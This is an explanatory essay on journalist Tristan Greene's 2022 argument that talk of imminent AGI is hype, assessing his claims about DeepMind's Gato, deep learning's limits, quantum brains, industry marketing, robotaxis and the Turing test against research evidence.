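# Tristan Greene's case that talk of imminent AGI is hype

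## Who is Tristan Greene, and what did he claim about AGI?

Tristan Greene is a US-based science and technology journalist who published four essays in May and June 2022 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could learn whatever a human can. He thought AGI was a long way off, probably beyond his readers' lifetimes. He doubted that deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI, would get there without some new idea. He also thought the companies that described AGI as imminent had a commercial interest in doing so. He did not call AGI impossible, and he wrote that he hoped DeepMind, the laboratory he was criticising, would succeed.

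One of these claims can be true when another is false. Someone might think deep learning is a dead end and still expect AGI in ten years by another route, and a company can oversell a forecast that turns out to be true. Greene tended to make them all together, so it takes some care to tell which one a given argument supports.

Greene came to journalism after ten years in the US Navy, where he worked as an information systems technician and shipboard engineer. According to his Live Science author page, *Tristan Greene*, he started as an intern at the technology news site The Next Web (TNW) in 2017 and eventually became managing editor of Neural, TNW's section on AI and "deep tech". He held that job when he wrote the 2022 essays. Later he was a staff writer at Cointelegraph, which covers cryptocurrency. In 2025 he co-founded the Center for AGI Investigations, where he looks into claims that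 AGI has emerged, and he has contributed to AGI Ethics News. He now writes for Live Science, mostly about quantum computing and occasionally about AGI, as in *Acing this new AI exam — which its creators say is the toughest* (2026).

Greene wrote as a reporter with opinions. His essays are quick, jokey responses to the week's news and contain no experiments or calculations of his own.

### What he meant by AGI

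People usually contrast AGI with narrow AI, which performs only the kinds of task it was built or trained for. A beginner's guide to AI at The Next Web gave self-driving cars and self-piloting cameras as examples. Its writer also expected that somebody would soon combine about a hundred narrow AIs into one seamless package. Greene later accused DeepMind of doing nearly that.

Greene gave his fullest account of what an AGI would be in Undark, a science magazine, on 2 June 2022. He wrote that an AGI could in theory learn anything a human can, given the same access to information, and would not need huge amounts of data for each task. For example, he wrote, a robot with an AGI on a chip inside it could learn tennis as people do, "by swinging a racket around and getting a feel for the game".

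He added that such a robot need not be sentient. It would have no thoughts or emotions and would just be very good at learning new tasks without human help, like the android C-3PO from *Star Wars* without the fretting. Greene concedes something to the optimists here by not requiring consciousness, which some people consider necessary for general intelligence.

On learning, though, his bar is high. What counts is how a machine comes by its skills, and the number of skills it has hardly matters. A system that can do 600 things, or 600,000, fails the test if people had to supply training data for each of them, while a machine that knew very little but picked up tennis in an afternoon would be most of the way there. (Taken quite literally, the standard is too strict even for people. An adult who picks up a racket for the first time has already had decades of practice at seeing, gripping and running.)

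Other people define AGI differently enough to change whether it seems imminent. According to Fortune (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind have suggested that an AI model should count as AGI only if it at least matches the median human in ten areas of cognition. The year before, a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had divided general intelligence into ten parts. A machine could in principle have every ability on either list without learning the way Greene's tennis player does, unless the list includes that sort of learning. Some eminent computer scientists have argued that text-generating models have already reached AGI, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

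Greene knew about this problem. In one of the 2022 essays he pointed out that there was no single metric for declaring that AGI had arrived, and he imagined DeepMind shouting "Eureka!" while Microsoft called it nonsense. He meant this as a complaint about the laboratories, but it is also awkward for him, because his own forecasts give dates for an event that, on his account, nobody has the authority to confirm.

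### Deep learning, scaling and Gato

Deep learning is a way of training a neural network, a program built from many layers of simple calculations, by adjusting the numbers inside it (its parameters) to reduce its errors on a body of data. Pre-training is the first and broadest stage, before the network is put to a particular use. A large language model (LLM) is a network trained in this way to predict the next piece of a text, and it writes by predicting one piece after another. In the spring of 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, the best-known LLM was OpenAI's GPT-3.

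Gato applied the same method to more than text. DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, unveiled it on 12 May 2022 and described the method in *A Generalist Agent* (2022). The engineers converted text, images, video game records and robot arm movements into tokens, small units of data that a model handles in sequence. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, on the resulting sequences, scoring it only on how well it predicted the text and the actions.

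Gato runs in a loop, which a person can start with a prompt, such as a demonstration of the task. The model receives an observation, such as a frame from a game, and produces an action one token at a time. The game or robot carries out the action, which yields the next observation. Each action can depend on only the last 1,024 tokens.

The accompanying paper, also called *A Generalist Agent* (2022), describes a network of about 1.2 billion parameters trained on 604 tasks. Strikingly, it used the same parameters for every task. It played Atari games, captioned pictures, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm, and the context determined whether it output words, button presses or joint movements.

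The essays also depend on the idea of scaling, which means making models larger and training them on more data with more computing power. Greene disputed the belief that continued scaling will lead to AGI. In his third essay, he summarised it as the belief that general intelligence will emerge if developers make a deep learning system big enough, feed it enough data, multiply its parameters, and improve the algorithms. Because his summary includes better algorithms, even by his account the optimists were not relying on more computing power alone.

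### Four essays in three weeks

Greene responded to Gato almost immediately with *DeepMind's astounding new 'Gato' AI makes me fear humans will never achieve AGI*, which The Next Web published on 13 May. He called the system arguably the most impressive all-in-one machine learning kit yet, but denied that it was a step towards AGI. He compared it to a games console that can store 600 games, rather than a single game that a person can play 600 ways, and called it "a bunch of pre-trained, narrow models bundled neatly". That description of the machinery is wrong, because Gato is one network with one set of parameters. The console comparison still holds, however, because Greene's definition of AGI depends on how the machine handles a 601st game.

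In the same essay, Greene gave his main reason for pessimism about when AGI would arrive. He wrote that DeepMind had worked on AGI for over a decade and OpenAI since 2015, but neither had solved what he considered the first problem, building an AI that can learn new things without training. He also wrote that DeepMind had taken OpenAI's dead end and made it more marketable, an early form of the charge that commercial interests were driving talk of AGI.

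The next day Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's creators, replied on Twitter that "The Game is Over!" and that what remained was a matter of scale. Greene held to his position in a second piece at The Next Web (2022), drawing on the scientist and author Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the scaling approach. He explained that he thought AGI must be very far away because Gato, GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were so impressive and yet, in his view, no more intelligent than a toaster.

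There is a reasonable thought behind this perverse-sounding claim. In the Undark essay, Greene put it more carefully, writing that many of the tasks Gato could do were ones people had once believed only an AGI could do. If ordinary systems keep passing such tests, the tests were never good evidence of general intelligence, and AGI may be further away than it looked. The same facts also allow the opposite reading. Perhaps general intelligence is largely made up of abilities like these, and each one a system gains brings AGI closer. Greene mostly assumed that this reading was mistaken rather than arguing against it.

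In his third essay, *Why the heck does big tech think human-level AI will emerge…*, published later in May, Greene went further. He suggested that biological brains may be quantum systems, and that if they are, an ordinary digital computer of any size would struggle to produce real intelligence. This is the weakest argument in the series. He went from "may" to being "99% certain" that human intelligence arose from quantum effects without offering evidence for either claim, though he also called the idea a "fantasy" he was pushing. The rest of his case doesn't depend on it, and he left it out when he wrote for Undark a little later.

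The Undark essay of 2 June is the calmest of the four and the best single statement of his view. In it he mentioned a recent trilogy of essays for Neural that set out his thinking, presumably the three just described, which appear close together on his author page, The Next Web's *All Articles By Tristan Greene*. He accused the believers in scaling of "skipping a few steps", and concluded that AGI would take "an entirely new conceptual approach to machine learning". But he granted that de Freitas and his colleagues knew they would have to create new algorithms and architectures. Both sides therefore expected new inventions, and they disagreed less than their rhetoric suggests. They differed over whether those inventions would make models like Gato bigger and better or replace them with something else. Greene never said how to tell a new algorithm from a new concept, which makes this part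 of his case hard to judge.

### How far away did he think it was?

Each essay contains something like a forecast, and no two are the same.

| Date in 2022 | Published in | Greene's words | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | The Next Web | AGI "won't be happening in our lifetimes" | AGI while his readers of 2022 are alive |
| After 14 May | The Next Web | "decades more away — centuries, perhaps" | AGI before about 2042 |
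| Later in May | The Next Web | "today, tomorrow, or in a more reasonable time frame", such as around the 2100s | No date at all |
| 2 June | Undark | "sometime around the early-to-mid 2100s" | AGI well before 2100 |

Greene does not claim in any of these pieces that AGI will never arrive. The word "never" appears in the 13 May headline as something he feared, but he declined to use it in the body, calling it one of science's few cursed words. By June he said outright that humanity would eventually achieve AGI.

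Greene also commits himself more firmly in some essays than in others. In the first, he wrote that Gato made it "seem like" AGI would not come in our lifetimes, which is not quite a prediction. His second forecast begins with "I fear" and ranges from "decades" to "centuries". "Decades" could mean the 2040s, well within most of his readers' lifetimes, so the near end is a bolder forecast than the one he had made a few days earlier. "Centuries" runs past 2200, later than anything in the Undark essay. Only in Undark did he offer a "best guess", a window of roughly fifty years that opens 78 years after he wrote. Since the 2100s also appear in the third essay, it is probably fairest to treat about a century as his tentative estimate.

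In the third essay, Greene conceded in passing that there was no reason to believe that DeepMind, OpenAI and the others would not find the answer today or tomorrow. This follows from his claim on 13 May that nobody knows how to make AGI work. If the missing ingredient is an idea, it could turn up in any year, and we can't predict when by extrapolating from past progress, so an honest forecast would have to span a wide range of dates.

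Greene's guess of the 2100s, by contrast, does not follow from anything in the essays. He cited no rate of progress and no survey of researchers, and he did not say why a new approach to machine learning would take eighty years to find rather than fifteen. His arguments, if sound, are reasons to doubt the people who said AGI was close, but they don't establish when it might arrive. One reader, commenting under the Undark piece, called the guess "STAGGERINGLY conservative/pessimistic" and thought even 2030 was possible, but did not derive that date either.

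## What did he say current AI could not do, and was he right in 2022?

Greene's technical complaint was about learning. In his reply to de Freitas at The Next Web, he wrote that a general intelligence "could learn to do new things without prior training". In Undark he added that it should be able to obtain its own data. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A general intelligence can learn new things without training, and it obtains the data it needs.
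2. Deep learning models only draw inferences from data that people have already supplied.
3. Making such a model bigger gives it more data and more parameters, but it remains the same kind of machine.
4. So scaling up deep learning will not produce AGI.

He never numbered the steps, and he left the third one unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

Greene's images of the console and the librarian both illustrate the claim about supplied data. The console's 600 games don't help it run a 601st, which somebody has to write and install, so this image is about skills that don't help one another. The librarian comes from the Undark essay, where Greene wrote that deep learning models are "only as good as their training libraries". Librarians can find and combine what is on the shelves, but they can't tell you anything that isn't there, and Greene's point is that a model's knowledge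 likewise stops at its training data.

Greene shifted between three meanings of "without training": learning a new task with no change to the model's parameters, learning without a huge body of data beforehand, and going out and gathering the data. By mid-2022 researchers had published evidence on all three, and it clearly supports him only on the quantity of data.

### Learning with the parameters fixed

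Two years before Gato, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, described how GPT-3 could pick up a task from instructions or examples in its prompt. They called this in-context learning. To test it they invented word puzzles that were unlikely to appear in the training text. In one, they put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word, so that "succession" became "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and GPT-3 had to restore the original. With only an instruction, it solved 8% of these. One worked example raised the score to 45%, and a hundred examples raised it to 67%. Nobody adjusted a parameter in between. (It didn't always work. On words spelled backwards, GPT-3 stayed below 1% even with a hundred examples.)

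Arithmetic is a good test of the librarian comparison. Given some examples, GPT-3 got 80% of three-digit additions right. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 addition problems, written in two common ways, and found only 17. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, which looks more like a mistake in calculation than a failure to find a stored answer.

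"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, says it was unclear how far the model was learning a new task from the prompt and how far it was recognising something similar from training, though unscrambling words seemed especially likely to be new learning. Either way, GPT-3 didn't retain the task after the conversation. The prompt could hold 2,048 tokens, and the user had to supply the examples again in the next conversation. A robot that learned tennis would presumably still be able to play the next day. GPT-3 lacked this lasting kind of learning, which researchers call continual learning.

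Gato did worse than GPT-3. *A Generalist Agent* reports that, in early tests on new environments, prompting Gato with a demonstration gave no significant improvement over no prompt. Its engineers attributed this to its short memory. One image could take up more than a hundred of the 1,024 tokens, so the prompt sometimes held only a few moments of the demonstration. Greene treated GPT-3 and Gato as much the same, but on this reading of "without training" his claim was true of Gato and at least doubtful of GPT-3.

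### The 601st game

Prompting did not work, so the Gato team taught the model new tasks by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of demonstrations. Although this is clearly training, the experiments still test Greene's console comparison because they show whether old skills help the model learn a new one.

The team kept all data for four tasks out of pre-training, then fine-tuned several versions of a smaller, 364-million-parameter Gato on each task. One had been pre-trained on all the other data, one only on similar tasks, and one only on text and images, while another had no pre-training.

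| New task | Did earlier training help? |
|---|---|
| Swinging a simulated pole upright | Yes, and training on everything helped most. Text and images alone did not help. |
| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | Yes, with a smaller advantage for training on everything. Text and images alone did harm. |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Yes, but similar 3D tasks were enough to come close to the maximum score. |
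| Boxing on an Atari console | No. The network with no earlier training seemed to do best. |

The result on Boxing matched Greene's image. The engineers suspected that the game looked too different from everything else in the data. The results on the other tasks did not match it, and neither did a test on a real robot arm. In all of Gato's earlier robot data, the arm stacked a red block on a blue one. The team now wanted it to stack blue on green, so they recorded 500 demonstrations in 2 hours and 45 minutes and added some simulated ones. After fine-tuning, the full-sized Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts.

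In his first essay for The Next Web, Greene quoted the researcher Mike Cook, who said outsiders might wrongly imagine that Gato could easily learn another ten or fifty tasks. Cook's doubt about how easily Gato could learn is fair, because a person would have needed only to hear the words "blue on green" to understand the task.

Sharing one network among so many tasks may also have hurt Gato's performance. When the team trained a network of the same size on Atari games alone, it beat the average human at 44 of them, while Gato did so at 23. The engineers took this as a sign that a bigger Gato would do better. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a review of research on AI that acts in physical or simulated surroundings, concluded that Gato did not yet fully benefit from its shared framework. Greene was right that Gato had a weakness here, but he overstated it.

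### How much data, and who gathered it?

Greene's strongest complaint was about the quantity of data. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, and Brown and colleagues conceded that this was much more text than a person sees in a lifetime. Gato's training data included 63 million recorded episodes of games and other control tasks. Greene thought a general intelligence could manage with a "tiny database" by working out which information mattered, "like a human deciding where to place their attention". Transformers have a mechanism called attention, which gives some parts of the input more weight than others. The Gato team found that it tracked the relevant objects on the screen, but it took all those episodes to train the model.

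Still, scaling did make models more efficient at learning new tasks. Brown and colleagues found that larger models usually gained more from the examples in a prompt. The Gato team likewise found that larger versions adapted to new block shapes from fewer demonstrations, and the largest matched the expert program after only ten. This improvement counts against the unstated third step of Greene's argument, although scaling did not reduce the amount of data the models needed in pre-training.

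Five years earlier, DeepMind itself had refuted Greene's generalisation about deep learning as far as gathering data was concerned. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, a program that had the rules of a game but no examples of human play. It started with random parameters and played against itself. For each position, its neural network estimated which moves were promising and who would win, and a search through possible continuations used those estimates to choose a move. After each game, training adjusted the parameters to bring the network's forecast closer to the result and its move estimates closer to the moves the search had favoured. AlphaZero then played again with the new parameters. It overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and the fully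 trained version lost none of the 100 games in their match.

AlphaZero was a deep learning system that produced its own data, but it needed a huge amount. It played 44 million games of chess in training, which would take someone playing fifty games a day about 2,400 years. Silver and colleagues also trained a separate network for each kind of game and supplied perfect rules, which the program used to work out where each move would lead. Nobody can give a tennis-playing robot perfect rules for the ball, the wind and its own arm. Greene could reasonably have said that obtaining data from the real world is much harder, but he didn't mention AlphaZero in any of the essays, and what he wrote about deep learning models was more sweeping.

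Most of Gato's game and control data came from specialist programs that had learned by trial and error, and Gato learned to imitate the recordings. Its engineers wrote that they had trained it this way for simplicity and saw no reason in principle why it could not learn by trial and error too. In mid-2022, GPT-3 could pick up some tasks without changing its parameters and AlphaZero could generate its own experience, but neither could do both, and both needed enormous amounts of data. Greene was right that nobody had combined these abilities, but his argument required that deep learning could not combine them, and he gave no reason to believe that.

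### De Freitas and Marcus

De Freitas's reply to Greene's first essay began "It's all about scale now!", but the thread listed other work that remained besides making models bigger: making them safer, more efficient and faster, and giving them smarter memory, more kinds of input and "INNOVATIVE DATA". The list also included "on/offline", which presumably meant learning from a system's own actions as well as from recordings. He asked for research on these problems and gave the example of S4, a network design meant to handle very long sequences.

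Much of this reads like a list of fixes for Gato. Better memory would let it learn from a longer demonstration, and online learning would let it gather experience. De Freitas could therefore accept nearly everything Greene said about Gato's failings and still expect engineering to fix them. In May 2022 he could not show that the fixes would work, so "The Game is Over!" was a forecast with no result to support it.

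De Freitas also wrote that research did not need "philosophy about symbols". This was probably a dig at Gary Marcus, who had long argued that AI should combine neural networks with the explicit manipulation of symbols that ordinary software uses. In *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, Marcus called de Freitas's position "Scaling-Uber-Alles", but admitted that the name was not entirely fair because de Freitas knew that size alone would not be enough. Marcus objected that the models kept making errors that suggested they did not understand what they were doing. For example, DALL-E 2 had trouble drawing a red cube on top of a blue cube. He thought these were the same kind of failures that critics of neural networks had described in 1988. He also pointed out that DeepMind's Murray Shanahan saw very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone would lead to human-level generalisation.

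One of Marcus's examples is weaker than it looks. In Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, he discussed three captions Gato wrote for a photograph of a baseball pitcher, two of which mentioned players who weren't in it. He called them the system's "top three guesses". According to the Gato team, they were the first three captions Gato produced with a fairly high degree of randomness. They were still wrong, but they weren't necessarily the best Gato could do.

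Greene replied to de Freitas that Gato, DALL-E and GPT-3 gave inconsistent results and needed filters against bias, and that human problems do not always have "a single, trainable solution". These complaints are about reliability rather than learning. A beginner at tennis is very unreliable but may still be learning fast. Greene would have done better to press de Freitas on the amount of data, or to ask which item on the list would let Gato learn its 605th task without 500 demonstrations.

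### The infinite monkeys

In his third essay for The Next Web, Greene compared scaling to the infinite monkey theorem, the idea that a monkey hitting keys at random forever will eventually type the works of Shakespeare. The comparison implies that believers in scaling are relying on luck and an enormous number of attempts.

Some arithmetic shows what is wrong with it. Suppose the keyboard has 27 keys, for the letters and the space, and the target is a 28-character line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel" (the biologist Richard Dawkins's example). The monkey's chance of typing it in one attempt is 1 in 27²⁸, or about 1 in 10⁴⁰. At a billion billion attempts a second, it would need on average more than 20,000 times the age of the universe. If someone instead tells the monkey after each keystroke whether the character is right, so that it keeps the correct ones and tries another key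 when it is wrong, it will finish in at most 27 × 28 = 756 keystrokes.

Training a neural network resembles the guided version, though the feedback works differently. For each token in the training text, the program computes a loss:

loss = −log p(correct token, given the tokens before it)

A network that gives the correct token a probability of 1 in 27, as a random typist would, has a loss of about 3.3. If it raises the probability to a half, the loss falls to about 0.7. After each batch of data, the program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. A monkey typing at random doesn't improve with practice, whereas Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3's loss kept falling smoothly as they used more computing power.

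Greene could argue more plausibly that reducing errors only improves a system at whatever the errors measure, and that getting good at predicting text may not lead to general intelligence. Brown and colleagues had already raised this worry. They noted that the loss treats every token as equally important, and they expected that scaling up pure prediction would probably hit limits. But they suggested remedies that researchers could pursue within deep learning: learning from human preferences, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and adding images. They agreed with Greene that a bigger predictor might not be enough, but not that the field needed an entirely new conceptual approach.

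### Are brains quantum computers?

Greene's doubts about ordinary computers rested on the idea that brains may be quantum systems. Brains are quantum systems in the sense that quantum mechanics governs all chemistry, including that of neurons. But it also governs the transistors in a laptop, so this doesn't show that there is anything laptops can't do. For Greene's argument to work, the brain would have to use quantum effects to compute, by keeping some of its parts in superposition, a combination of several states at once, for long enough to affect a thought.

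Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how long such a state could last. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a neuron that was both firing and not firing would have a million ions on both sides at once. Any particle that hits one of these ions carries away information about its position, which destroys the superposition, a process called decoherence. This takes roughly 1/(N × n × σ × v), where N is the number of ions, n the density of particles that could hit them, σ the size of the target each ion presents and v the speed of the collisions. The result is about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. A neuron takes around a thousandth of a second to fire, so the superposition would be gone long before it could matter. Tegmark got 10⁻¹³ seconds for microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells that the physicist Roger Penrose had proposed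 as the site of quantum computing.

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński objected in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* that Tegmark had analysed the wrong model of microtubules, and that his formula made superpositions last longer at higher temperatures, the reverse of what physicists observe. They estimated that superpositions last between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds, or perhaps as much as a tenth of a second if orderly layers of water shield the microtubules. But they agreed with Tegmark that superpositions of whole neurons firing were unlikely.

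Greene had proposed looking to quantum computing for cues, but of these critics only Hagan and colleagues give him a reason to. Pinguelli Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, thought Tegmark had not ruled out a quantum brain but rejected the microtubule model. Kurita, in *Indispensable Role of Quantum Theory in the Brain Dynamics*, denied that decoherence makes the brain classical but accepted that its neural networks cannot work as quantum computers. A reply that borrowed Tegmark's title, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), defended a quantum theory of mind that expressly does not rely on the effects quantum computers use.

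Even if they are right, an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum system to any accuracy, given enough time and memory. But a full description of n two-state particles generally takes 2ⁿ numbers. That is about 10¹⁵ for 50 particles and 10⁹⁰ for 300, and the second figure exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. So copying a quantum brain might take far too much time and memory to be practical, which would fit Greene's word "struggle", but a binary machine could still do it in principle. Penrose made the stronger claim that human understanding involves something no computation can reproduce. If that were true, an ordinary quantum computer would not help either, because it can compute only what a classical computer could also compute, given enough time.

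AI also does not need to copy the brain to match its abilities. AlphaZero ran on conventional chips and played chess better than any person, whatever role microtubules play in human thought.

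## Why did he see marketing behind the claims?

Greene thought companies talked of imminent AGI because it brought them money and admiration, whether or not AGI was coming. This was his explanation for why so many capable people at DeepMind and OpenAI were betting on deep learning, which he considered plainly a dead end. Replying to de Freitas in The Next Web, he called Gato's creators "obviously brilliant" and the labs' work "science at the cutting-edge". He also listed earlier promises about AI that had come to nothing, and complained that nobody had the authority to say whether AGI had arrived.

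### Goodwill and capital

At the end of his first essay on Gato, for The Next Web, Greene accused DeepMind and OpenAI of generating "goodwill and capital" through their "steely-eyed insistence that AGI was just around the corner". He said they would have to show a return at some point. He expected Gato to make a lot of money, and thought Alphabet's chief executive should either turn it into a product or push DeepMind from research towards development. In the third essay, also for The Next Web, he described scaling as the infinite monkey theorem turned into a business model.

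Greene had been suspicious since at least 2020, when he wrote in an instalment of The Next Web's *A beginner’s guide to AI* on separating hype from reality that investors and startups were "making a mint" on worthless products, such as systems that supposedly predicted crime or picked good job candidates. He partly blamed technology journalists. Nine days before DeepMind unveiled Gato, he argued in The Next Web's *AI research is a dumpster fire and Google’s holding the matches* (2022) that the field put making money from algorithms ahead of advancing the science. His main evidence was that Google had fired three researchers after they challenged its work or raised ethical concerns. Google said the work of two of them, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, wasn't good enough. If Greene was right about the firings, they are better evidence than a profit motive alone, because they show how a company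 could keep awkward findings from the public.

Greene had been much kinder to OpenAI four years earlier. In The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), he wrote, "Thankfully OpenAI is a non-profit," reasoning that it could concentrate on technology without having to please shareholders. In 2019, OpenAI set up a profit-making arm and took a billion dollars from Microsoft. Greene's opinion of the company changed after this, which suggests that he objected to the money rather than the ambition.

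The word "insistence" is the problem with the accusation, because Greene quoted no statement from either company that AGI was close, and de Freitas had not yet tweeted. In his next piece, Greene acknowledged that DeepMind had not called Gato capable of general intelligence. He thought de Freitas's thread, which began "My opinion", was perhaps the boldest statement anyone there had made. Other members of the Gato team were more cautious. In an article excerpted at downes.ca, Jackie Kay compared forecasting AGI to predicting the stock market, and Scott Reed said most people in machine learning would "studiously avoid answering". OpenAI had no timeline for AGI when Greene wrote about it in 2018.

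The charge fits the following years better. In February 2023, three months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI published a mission statement called "Planning for AGI and Beyond". Bareis (2026) begins *Ask Me Anything*, a study of how ChatGPT came to be hyped, with that document. Bareis describes some of the hype as a spectacle of competition between technology giants and some as a choice between apocalypse and a quasi-religious calling. In *AI's False Gods* (2025), the AI Now Institute goes further than Greene did, arguing that fear of AGI has promoted the industry as effectively as hope has. By 2024, even DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis was complaining about "hype" and "grifting", Sloan reported in *Is AI the new crypto?* (2024).

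If companies have a reason to exaggerate, their announcements are weak evidence that AGI is close, but the motive to exaggerate is not evidence that AGI is far off. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is close. Suppose also that a company would announce that it was close 90% of the time if this were true and, because announcements bring in money, 80% of the time if it were false. On hearing the announcement, the reader should move from 20% to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.64), or about 22%. Greene wanted the reader to end up much lower than that, so he needed his technical arguments.

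Evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty would help more. Outsiders could choose tasks after the company had finished training, keep them secret, run the model themselves and count every attempt. Greene asked for some of this. He wrote that it remained to be seen how Gato would perform once people outside DeepMind could use it, and in 2020 he had complained that enthusiasts ran GPT-3 several times and showed off the best result. In Undark he also credited DeepMind with showing its work, which gave the company "every opportunity" to prove him wrong. DeepMind published Gato's failure at Boxing, which a company interested only in marketing would have had little reason to do.

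### Radiologists, crime and robotaxis

The third essay opens with four claims: that it was time to stop training radiologists, that AI could predict crimes, that a neural network could tell whether someone was gay, and that a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road by the end of 2020. Greene introduced them as examples of "big tech's boldest claims", but only the last was a large technology company's promise about its own product. The claim about sexuality came from a 2017 study by two Stanford researchers. Small specialist firms sold crime prediction. The advice about radiologists came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Hinton worked part-time at Google, but he was also a professor giving his opinion, and he wasn't selling a radiology product. People can evidently get carried away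 about AI without a commercial motive.

Greene was right about radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American training programmes in diagnostic radiology had offered a record 1,208 places that year, and that vacancies were at an all-time high. Software could match or beat doctors at spotting particular conditions on standard test images, but it did less well in hospitals, and reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. Hinton later conceded that he had spoken too broadly and got the timing wrong.

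On crime, Greene wrote that anyone who said AI could predict it was "selling something". The best evidence for the software did come from interested parties. George Mohler and colleagues, some of whom had founded the crime-prediction company PredPol, reported in 2015 that patrols guided by their forecasts had reduced crime in Los Angeles by 7.4% on average. The Next Web's *Predictive policing AI is a bigger scam than psychic detectives* (2019) reported that Palo Alto dropped its system after three years and got no value from it. The article also held that nobody could meaningfully measure whether such software worked, but journalists at The Markup did so in 2023. They compared 23,631 PredPol predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with the crimes that police there had recorded, and fewer than one in 200 matched. This result is a much stronger objection to the software than PredPol's commercial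 interest in it.

Greene made his worst factual mistake on robotaxis. He wrote in May 2022 that there were "exactly zero self-driving robotaxis in the world right now", not counting experimental test vehicles. Waymo, which belongs to Alphabet as DeepMind does, had announced on 8 October 2020 that it was opening its fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix (Waymo, 2020). Tech Brew (2021) reported that by August 2021 anyone with a smartphone and a credit card could hail a car with nobody at the wheel within a 50-square-mile area around Chandler, Arizona. A reporter did so for Wrangler News' *My 90 minutes with Waymo* (2022) and waited seven minutes. A few days after Greene's essay, his own outlet, The Next Web, described the service in *Cruise becomes the first paid driverless robotaxis in California* (2022).

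He may have been thinking of a car that can drive anywhere in any conditions, which engineers call Level 5. He had used that standard in his 2020 guide, and no company met it. The robotaxi services of 2022 were small. California's regulator, the CPUC, let Cruise charge for rides in 30 cars, at up to 30 miles an hour, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and not in heavy rain or fog. Cruise lost its driverless permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding robotaxis. But even a service limited to one suburb is a taxi service, and carrying paying passengers is more than testing.

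By September 2026 Waymo was operating in 14 cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. That month it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, about 51,000 a day, though its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Tesla's record fits Greene's account much better. Elon Musk has said every year since 2018 that the company would solve self-driving that year or the next, according to Electrek's *Is Elon Musk delusional or lying about Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’?* (2025). When that article appeared, Tesla's few robotaxis in Austin still carried supervisors who could stop the car. His forecasts were still wrong in June 2026, according to CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder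 Than I Remembered* (2026).

Greene's list is limited as evidence about AGI because it contains only failures. To learn how often bold claims about AI come true, he would have had to count the successes too. For example, it was sensible to ignore Musk's dates in 2019, but anyone who concluded from them that driverless taxis did not exist would have been wrong within two years, because another company had built some.

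### The ten-minute Turing test

One bold claim in the same essay has held up fairly well. Alex Dimakis, then at the University of Texas at Austin, had tweeted that he would rather discuss "human-level intelligence" than AGI, and that one clear goal was to pass the Turing test in a ten-minute chat. He thought this could happen "from scale and existing methods alone". In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge chats by text and tries to tell a machine from a person.

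Greene objected that Dimakis had made the test far too easy to pass, comparing it to putting the goalposts on the 49-yard line. GPT-3 already produced occasional passages that seemed to make sense, and Greene doubted it would be long before a model could keep up the illusion for ten, twenty or thirty minutes. He thought the Turing test rewarded conjuring tricks and wished Turing had never suggested it.

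In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) ran a Turing test with about 280 people, some of them students in San Diego and the rest recruited online. Each judge held two text conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with a machine, then said which was the person. A judge guessing at random would take the machine for the person half the time. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges took it for the person 73% of the time. With the same instructions, Meta's Llama 3.1 was chosen 56% of the time, which was not statistically distinguishable from how often judges chose the people it was up against.

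Five minutes is half of what Dimakis asked for, and Greene understood him to mean an expert judge, while most of these judges were not experts. Still, Dimakis had said that existing methods would be enough to pass, and less than three years later they very nearly were. Greene's essays gave readers no reason to doubt that prediction, since he half expected a pass himself, though he denied that it would mean much.

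The details of the experiment support him. Without the persona, GPT-4.5's score fell from 73% to 36%. The model itself was the same, so the persona instructions must have made it seem more human without making it more intelligent. GPT-4o, a capable model that received no persona, scored 21%, slightly below the 23% for ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly rephrases what the user types. A test on which ELIZA scores about as well as GPT-4o is a poor measure of general intelligence. A score of 73% means that judges usually took the real person for the machine, though nobody would conclude that those people lacked intelligence. The test also didn't measure whether a model could learn a new skill and keep it, which was what Greene cared about.

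### Who could declare that AGI had arrived?

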